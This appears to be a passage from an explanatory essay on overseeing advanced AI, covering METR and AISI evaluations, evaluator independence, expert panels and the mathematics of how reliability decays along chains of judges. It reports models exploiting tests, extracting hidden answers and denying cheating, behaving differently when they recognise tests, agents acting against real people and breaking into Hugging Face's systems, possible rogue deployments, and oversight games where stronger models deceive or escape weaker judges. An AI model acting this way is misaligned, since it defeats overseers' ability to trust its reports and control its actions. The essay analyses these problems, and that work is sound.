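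A lay reader can still be fairly confident that there was some acceleration, because all of METR's ways of analysing the index showed it. Believing the figure of two means trusting METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of speed. That argument no longer works once the unreleased internal models are included.

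### When the model cheats

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had full use of the model but more trouble measuring it. OpenAI supplied two versions and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. METR gives models software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person would take, and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time.

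Sol exploited the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts, as METR (2026) reported in June:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
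| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The first figure is METR's usual one, and it may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. The last is surely too high. Leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

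METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That was sensible, but once the independent test broke down, the conclusion rested partly on the developer's own figures.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most of them denied it when asked, so an evaluator can't determine whether a model cheated by asking it.

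Models can also sometimes recognise a test, and METR saw Sol reasoning about its setting. If a model behaves better in settings it identifies as tests, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed and reported the misbehaviour, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But the misbehaviour a developer catches may be the kind that is easiest to catch. METR acknowledges this problem, and writes that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. To tell a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour, evaluators would have to know how the developer trained and monitored it. METR says a traditional test before release can't provide this knowledge, because getting it requires deep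 access to the developer's internal systems.

### Who can refuse whom

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them, so money is less of a worry than it was with Gujarat's pollution auditors. But a company that dislikes an evaluator can stop inviting it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

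The terms of access differ a lot. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR says their review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had agreed to better terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make the deployment very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could hide its own confidential information, or leave partway through without METR telling anyone. A reader therefore can't tell whether a fifth company dropped out, perhaps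 because it didn't like METR's findings. METR also admits that, with its working relationships in mind, it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was hard to defend and not very relevant.

The harshest criticism concerns personal ties. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.

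This is a fair complaint, but accountants are much easier to replace than AI evaluators. Many of the people who understand the newest models learned about them by working at the companies or from friends who work there, which gives them loyalties as well as knowledge. Among the NIH grant reviewers Li studied, such knowledge helped slightly more than bias hurt. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI evaluators, so the balance may differ for them.

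Anthropic agrees that evaluators should be independent, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that they shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. In the same announcement, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and Anthropic can still make them remove certain sensitive findings. They don't depend on Anthropic for their wages, but they could hardly do this work without its equipment.

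AISI gets its money from the British government, but it also needs the companies' cooperation. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month. In October, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. Until Illinois's mandatory audits begin in 2028, outside scrutiny of these models depends mostly on the companies' invitations and promises.

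Evaluators can also cause harm. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, AI agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened its controls, and then resumed most of its work around 1 October. Those controls make the tests safer but may also make them less like a real attack.

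### Correcting Anthropic

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows what an outsider can add. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

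METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and nobody had reported the model doing it. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, though its evidence didn't support it very well. An outside reader had little chance of noticing the miscounted answer, because the survey was internal and the report only summarised it.

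The next disagreement was about wording. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was accurate, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number.

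METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

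These cases are some evidence that METR doesn't just repeat what Anthropic tells it. They are weaker evidence that METR would catch a company trying to deceive it, because METR corrected Anthropic using figures that Anthropic had supplied.

### The Owls

METR and AISI report their findings. A minister may also want to know whether most specialists agree with them. Collins and Evans proposed a body to find this out in their 2017 book *Why Democracies Need Science*. They called its members the Owls because an owl can turn its head to look both ways. Some would be scientists who understand how social life affects science, and others would be social scientists who know the sciences well.

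The Owls would tell the government what the specialists think and how strongly they agree. They wouldn't recommend a policy, which Collins and Evans leave to politicians.

Good Owls could have helped in some of the earlier cases by telling Mbeki how little support the mavericks had and telling Congress that physicists no longer believed Weber. They would have needed to talk to the specialists often enough to know whose work the specialists ignored, but they would not have needed to decide who was right about the science.

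AI would be a hard subject for the Owls. Many of the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that sell them, and can't discuss some of the best evidence because it is confidential. The Owls could spend years talking with AI researchers and still not hear about the results that Anthropic had METR remove. Specialists' views can also change between one meeting and the next.

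### Two international panels

Two international bodies already do part of the Owls' job. One is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. About thirty countries and several international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, but the specialists who wrote the report had the final say over its content.

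The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members, who come from all regions, and the Assembly appointed them. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Because he helps lead both bodies, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies would be.

A panel with members from every region will probably be taken seriously in more countries, but its members may not be the 40 people who know the most about AI. Scientists need to be free of political influence to be believed, while governments are more likely to use an assessment that takes account of political realities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the balance between independence and political relevance as fragile and warns that institutions that lose it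 tend to decline.

The panel's 40 members could not each be specialists in everything it covers. Its first report, published on 1 July 2026, deals with seven areas, including economics, human rights, child safety and the science of AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). For most of the report, most members must have relied on the judgment of a few colleagues.

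The bodies also handle disagreement differently. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report described the range of opinion. It reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the result would be so severe. This is close to what the Owls would do when there is no consensus, and it is useful to a minister whose adviser has told him that all the experts agree.

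The UN panel tends to present a single view. Critics have objected even to its definition of AI, which Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, describes as the consensus of its 40 experts. He complains that the definition leaves out the people who design and train AI systems, which makes it harder to hold them responsible for the harm those systems cause. Wynne made much the same objection to risk assessments. Agreement among the 40 experts doesn't answer this objection, because they may all have overlooked the same thing.

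The UN Scientific Panel on AI's first short brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concerns AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was evaluating them. The brief gives two explanations. The default explanation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat uncertainty about one as reassuring.

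This is a careful position, but the panel's summary doesn't show how many of the 40 lean towards each explanation, which the Owls would be meant to show. If nearly all of the 40 think bad security mostly caused the breach, a government should start with security rules, but if half blame the training, better security alone may not be enough.

Experts probably agree on narrower questions, such as whether models sometimes cheat on tests, but they plainly don't agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Waiting for a consensus on that may be a mistake. The UN panel warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it. In the meantime, a panel could ask each member for an answer separately, before they discuss the question, and publish the spread of answers. A minister could then see whether 38 of the 40 members agreed or only 21.

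## How reliability passes along a chain of judges

Even if all 40 members of a panel agreed, each would be relying on research they had never checked. Specialists do this all the time, including in their own fields. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig describes a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The physicists then split into five groups, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 of the kind they wanted. Hardwig writes that many authors of a paper like this won't know where a given number in it came from. All 99 were experimenters, so none of them could have revised the theory to fit the result, and most theorists couldn't have run the experiment.

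Hardwig describes B's reliance on an expert, A, as B having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe some claim. If B isn't sure about A, he can ask C, as the prostate patient might ask his family doctor, but he has then "only extended and refined this reliance". The chain has to end with somebody who has the evidence, because a claim doesn't become better supported when more people hear that A believes it.

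Hardwig still thinks B should usually defer, since even a lesser expert's opinion is better than B's own. The physics paper is an odder case because nobody has all the evidence for it. Hardwig suggests that either people can know things without having the evidence, or the group knows the result though no single member does.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) that people now specialise so narrowly that experts in different fields can't follow one another's reasoning. He counts practical trades among these fields. Lumsden and Ulatowski, in *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment*, repeat his story of standing on his roof, unable to understand what the roofer was telling him.

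Many practical arguments draw on several such fields. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, illustrates Millgram's point with the choice of shielding for a nuclear reactor. The premises come from particle physics, chemists draw inferences from them, and nuclear engineers reach the conclusion. No single person controls every step, so mistakes can enter where one field relies on another. A chemist might know that a certain coating breaks down in heat but never hear that the engineers' argument depends on that coating.

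Society leaves much of the work of connecting these fields to journalists, civil servants and lawyers. Schliesser (2023), in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I*, calls them certified generalists and says they often look completely out of their depth. He adds that the problem is getting worse because people increasingly rely on machines whose inner workings they can't see.

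### From a newspaper reader to an AI system

Suppose that an AI system more capable than any physicist designs a new kind of reactor shielding and produces a long argument that it is safe. A newspaper reader who lives near the reactor wants to know whether to believe this. The chain between them might look like this:

| Link | What it can see | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper reader | A report that the regulator has approved the shielding | That the regulator asked the right people |
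| Regulator or journalist | The evaluator's report, and who paid for it | That the evaluator's methods were good enough |
| Evaluator | The physicist's opinion, and how the AI system did on earlier problems | That the physicist understood the design |
| Physicist | The steps she can follow, and the checking model's list of objections | The steps she can't follow |
| Checking model | Every line of the argument | That it would recognise a mistake by a stronger system |
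| Advanced AI system | The argument and the data behind it | That the data are right |

The checking model is the only judge that reads the whole argument, and it is weaker than the system that wrote it. Everyone below the physicist in the chain judges people and procedures. They may do this well, and the regulator may be very good at spotting an evaluator's conflict of interest, but none of them would notice a wrong equation.

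### How a verdict wears down

Suppose each judge in the chain passes on a yes or no. The checking model gives the right verdict on the argument with probability *r*, and each later judge accurately passes on the previous verdict with the same probability. Their mistakes are independent and equally likely in either direction.

If *r* is 0.9, the model is right 90% of the time. The physicist ends up with the right verdict if neither of them makes a mistake, which happens 81% of the time, or if both do and her mistake cancels the model's, which happens 1% of the time. That makes 82%. In general, after *n* links,

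probability of a right verdict = ½(1 + (2r − 1)ⁿ)

The quantity 2*r* − 1 measures how much better a link is than a coin toss. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge. Each new link multiplies the chain's remaining advantage by this quantity, so when *r* is 0.9, 80% of that advantage is left after each link.

| Verdict reaches | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| Checking model | 0.90 |
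| Physicist | 0.82 |
| Evaluator | 0.76 |
| Regulator | 0.70 |
| Reader | 0.66 |

If mistakes never cancelled, the reader's reliability would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) proposes building AI systems out of many small models. It uses this more pessimistic formula for models that work in series, because a second mistake in a long calculation seldom corrects the first.

The links in a real chain are not equally reliable. A newspaper will nearly always report a regulator's decision correctly, whereas a weak model checking a much stronger one may often be wrong. If the checking model is right 70% of the time and the other four links 99% of the time, the reader's verdict is right about 68% of the time. Making those four links perfect would raise this only to 70%.

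The later judges can't recover what the checking model missed if all they have is its verdict. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. When each person in a chain receives only what the previous one passed on, nobody can have more information about the original than the person before them. Someone with a bad photocopy can darken it or retype it, but she can't restore a line that the copier cut off. Similarly, a regulator who knows that an evaluator is too lenient can discount all her approvals, but he can't tell which are mistaken.

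The theorem doesn't apply to a judge who has other evidence. If the physicist tests a sample of the shielding herself, she may get evidence that the checking model didn't have.

### What an endorsement is worth

A judge's approval can be more or less reliable than her rejection, because she may pass unsound claims and reject sound ones at different rates. Suppose 70 of an AI system's 100 claims are sound, and a judge passes 63 of them (90%). The reliability of her approval then depends on how many of the 30 unsound claims she also passes.

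| Share of unsound claims she passes | Chance that a passed claim is sound | Chance that a rejected claim is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 ÷ (63 + 3) = 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 63 ÷ (63 + 18) = 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 90% | 63 ÷ (63 + 27) = 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last row, she approves nine in ten sound claims and nine in ten unsound ones. Her ratio, in Goldman's terms, is therefore one, and her approval is no evidence that a claim is sound.

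She may not notice that she has moved from the first row to the last, because she still passes 90% of the sound claims and the unsound claims that fool her look sound to her. This shift could easily happen as AI systems improve, if their remaining mistakes are the hardest to see.

The claims might still become more trustworthy. If 95% of a better system's claims are sound, 95% of those that pass a worthless check are sound too. People would have good reason to believe the system, but the check would not be part of that reason. If a later version were worse, or had learned to mislead people, the check would not detect the change.

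### Judges who make the same mistakes

One remedy is to have several judges examine the claim separately. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right in about 90% of cases. If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time and two of the judges are redundant. The majority can even do worse than any one judge. If each of the three possible pairs of judges is wrong together on a different 10% of the claims, every judge is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

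Shared mistakes do less harm when each judge has a different part of the job and all the parts have to be right. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) works this out for models that combine answers to smaller problems. If three parts each go wrong in 10% of cases, the whole is right 90% of the time when they fail in the same cases, but may be right only 70% of the time when they fail in different cases. A regulator who wants second opinions on the same question should therefore look for people who think differently, but this matters less when she divides up a long inspection.

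Language models seem to share a lot of mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. A judge that marked answers by comparing them with its own would therefore pass about 60% of the wrong answers to questions it also got wrong, which is the share in the middle row of the table above.

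Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but choosing a model from another company does not always prevent this overlap. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They had to allow for the fact that good models agree a lot simply because they are both right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The older measure that Goel and colleagues built on therefore counts only agreement beyond this:

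similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

Some of the trend might come from faulty questions. If a question's official answer is wrong, good models that all give the right one will appear to share a mistake. Goel and colleagues found that hard questions explained little of the trend, but a question can be faulty without being hard.

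In the same study, models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

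Taking a vote among models may therefore add little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Some of this difference must come from including weaker models in the vote. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so their mistakes were unlikely to cancel out. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that helps little if the user doesn't know which one.

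Confidence isn't a reliable sign that a judge is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a small test in which all four models from OpenAI and Anthropic were wrong on six of 46 hard science questions. When models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, they usually repeated it each time they were asked.

### When the judge is weaker

A judge that compares answers with its own will mark a right answer wrong when its own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, models underrated more accurate models. They also overrated less accurate ones, whose mistakes they often shared. A weak judge would therefore tend to make a strong system and a mediocre one look more alike than they are.

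A system that is trying to deceive the judge is harder still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models play four games in which one side tries to mislead or escape and the other tries to stop it. They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess, in which a judge rated *G* beats a deceiver rated *D* with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − G)/400))

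They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. A 400-point gap there means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. From the trends in each game, Engels and colleagues estimated how often a judge could successfully oversee a system 400 points above it:

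| Game | The judge's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly working against the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden flaw that another model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate had by far the highest success rate, but 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

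These estimates come from fairly simple games and from models well behind today's. Researchers also told the models to deceive, and instructed deception may be easier to detect than deception learned in training. The flaws hidden in the programs were often obvious to people.

The separate trends for judges and deceivers are more encouraging than the totals. In Mafia, debate and the wargames, a given increase in general ability improved the judges more than the deceivers. The deceivers gained more only in the programming game, and that was because stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, not because they were better at hiding it from the judge.

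### Can small steps go on for ever?

If a 400-point gap is too large, people could try to cross it in smaller steps. They would check a model only slightly stronger than themselves, use it to check a slightly stronger one, and so on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one of several proposed versions, recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences help to train more capable models, which then help to train the next.

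Chess has a ladder of this kind. A beginner can't judge the world champion's moves, but he knows that the best player in his club beats him, that she loses to the regional champion, and so on up to the top. Each comparison is between players of fairly similar strength. The ladder works because anyone can see who won a game, so nobody has to trust the club player's opinion of the regional champion. Research proposals usually can't be compared this way, and the models tested in *TASTE* were poor at predicting which proposal researchers would prefer.

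When results aren't visible, every step depends on a judgement, and every judgement has to succeed. With Engels and colleagues' formula, we can calculate when extra steps help. Suppose the total gap is 400 points, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating, both as a judge and as a deceiver. In the middle column below, a judge and a deceiver of equal ability are evenly matched. In the right-hand column, the game favours the judge, who wins ten times out of eleven against an equally able deceiver.

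| Number of steps | Success if the game favours neither side | Success if the game favours the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 31% |

When the game favours neither side, the judge wins even a tiny step only about half the time, so ten such steps in a row are much less likely to succeed than one large step. When it favours the judge, two steps are better than one, but ten are worse. Engels and colleagues show that there is a best step size, however strongly the game favours the judge. Under these assumptions, it approaches about 174 points. Below that size, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of a closer match.

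If every step in a chain carries the same risk of failure, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail. With a 1% risk at each step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is about 37%, and it keeps falling towards zero as steps are added. But if the risk shrinks quickly enough, even an endless chain can succeed. If the first step fails 10% of the time and the risk halves at each step after that, the whole chain succeeds about 81% of the time. Something like this could happen if judges gain more from general ability than deceivers do, as they did in three of the four games, but the trends would have to continue far beyond any model that Engels and colleagues tested.

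Supporters of small steps can also point out that a student can outperform its teacher. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already been trained on the task. Across 15 tasks, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their teachers' 79.2%. The formula for the chain leaves out this kind of improvement because it assumes that each link has only the information the last one passed on. A stronger model also has knowledge of its own and can ignore some of its teacher's mistakes.

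In the same experiment, the larger models gained most on tasks where they and their teachers made different mistakes. Small steps make such differences less likely. The natural choice for a slightly weaker judge is last year's model from the same company, and Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company and of similar size make more of the same mistakes. A small gap makes the work easier for the judge to follow, but it also makes it more likely that both models have the same blind spot, which the next judge up may well share.

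Engels and colleagues treat the steps as independent, but they say one step could make the next safer or riskier. The worst case is a model partway up the chain that learns to deceive. Everyone below would rely on it to judge the models above, so the later steps could all appear to succeed.

More judges at each step would help if their mistakes were independent. If each of the five links in the reactor example had three judges, each right 90% of the time and relying on the majority verdict of the previous three, the reader's verdict would be right about 87% of the time instead of 66%. Reliability would still fall as the chain grew longer. *Cognitive Cells* proposes a stronger remedy, in which every few steps a group of checkers examines the work so far and corrects it. The chain could then be any length, provided the checkers make fewer mistakes than have built up since the last check.

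The case for endless small steps therefore has to assume that someone at every level can go back to the work itself and find the mistakes without relying on the level above. That is plausible for a fairly short chain in a subject where checking is much easier than producing the work. There is little evidence for it in subjects where the best judges already disagree, and adding more steps doesn't provide that evidence.

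### Shortening the chain

It may be better to remove links from the chain. An engineer can put a slab of the new shielding in front of a neutron source and measure how many neutrons get through. She doesn't have to follow the AI system's argument or know whether the checking model understood it. The regulator then relies on her and her instruments, and other laboratories can check both by repeating the measurement.

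A proof checker does the same for mathematics, though people still have to make sure it has checked the right statement. Part of an ordinary argument can sometimes be checked this way too. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether small models could detect deception by larger ones. Models judging unaided did worse as the deceiving model grew stronger, and asking them to reason step by step didn't reliably help. In the alternative method, the judge only picks out basic facts from the record of the other model's actions, and a conventional program works out what follows from them. With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) did well at detecting deception by a model with 72 billion, and far better than the best unaided judge. But the program can't check whether the facts it receives are true, so if the larger model has invented a measurement,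 somebody still has to repeat the measurement to find out.

Observed outcomes can shorten a chain even without a planned test. In answering Millgram, Nguyen argues that working reactors give people a reason to trust particle physics, and that people can withdraw their trust in a field if the fields that rely on it start to fail. Millgram (2018), in *Are you Serious?*, replies that it is often hard to tell which field deserves the credit or the blame. Working reactors are evidence that some of physics is sound, but an outsider doesn't know which parts the engineers used, and the reactors would probably still work if string theory were wrong. He suggests looking for a pattern of trouble across several fields and then inspecting the field they all depend on.

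The same difficulty would arise with an AI system that contributed to thousands of projects. A crack in one bridge might be due to the design, the steel or the builders. But if bridges, dams and tunnels that had only the AI system in common all began to crack, investigators would have good reason to examine it. By then, many people might be relying on its work.

Explanations are a poorer basis for judging experts than results are. Heather Douglas, replying to Millgram in *Resisting the Great Endarkenment*, proposes that experts explain themselves to outsiders when their success is hard to see. Millgram answers that his students can keep raising objections to a philosophical argument until he tells them it's time to move on. It takes years of experience to know which objections matter. A physicist reading an AI system's explanation of its shielding could be in the same position as the students,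 with plenty of objections but no way to tell whether any are serious.

The neutron test is also limited, because it only shows how the shielding behaves when it is new. The shielding might become brittle after thirty years of radiation, which an afternoon's test can't show. Engineers already face this problem with the steel vessel around a reactor's core. They keep samples of the steel inside the vessel and periodically remove some for testing. The samples usually sit closer to the core than the vessel wall does, so they age faster, and engineers can detect damage in them before it occurs in the wall.
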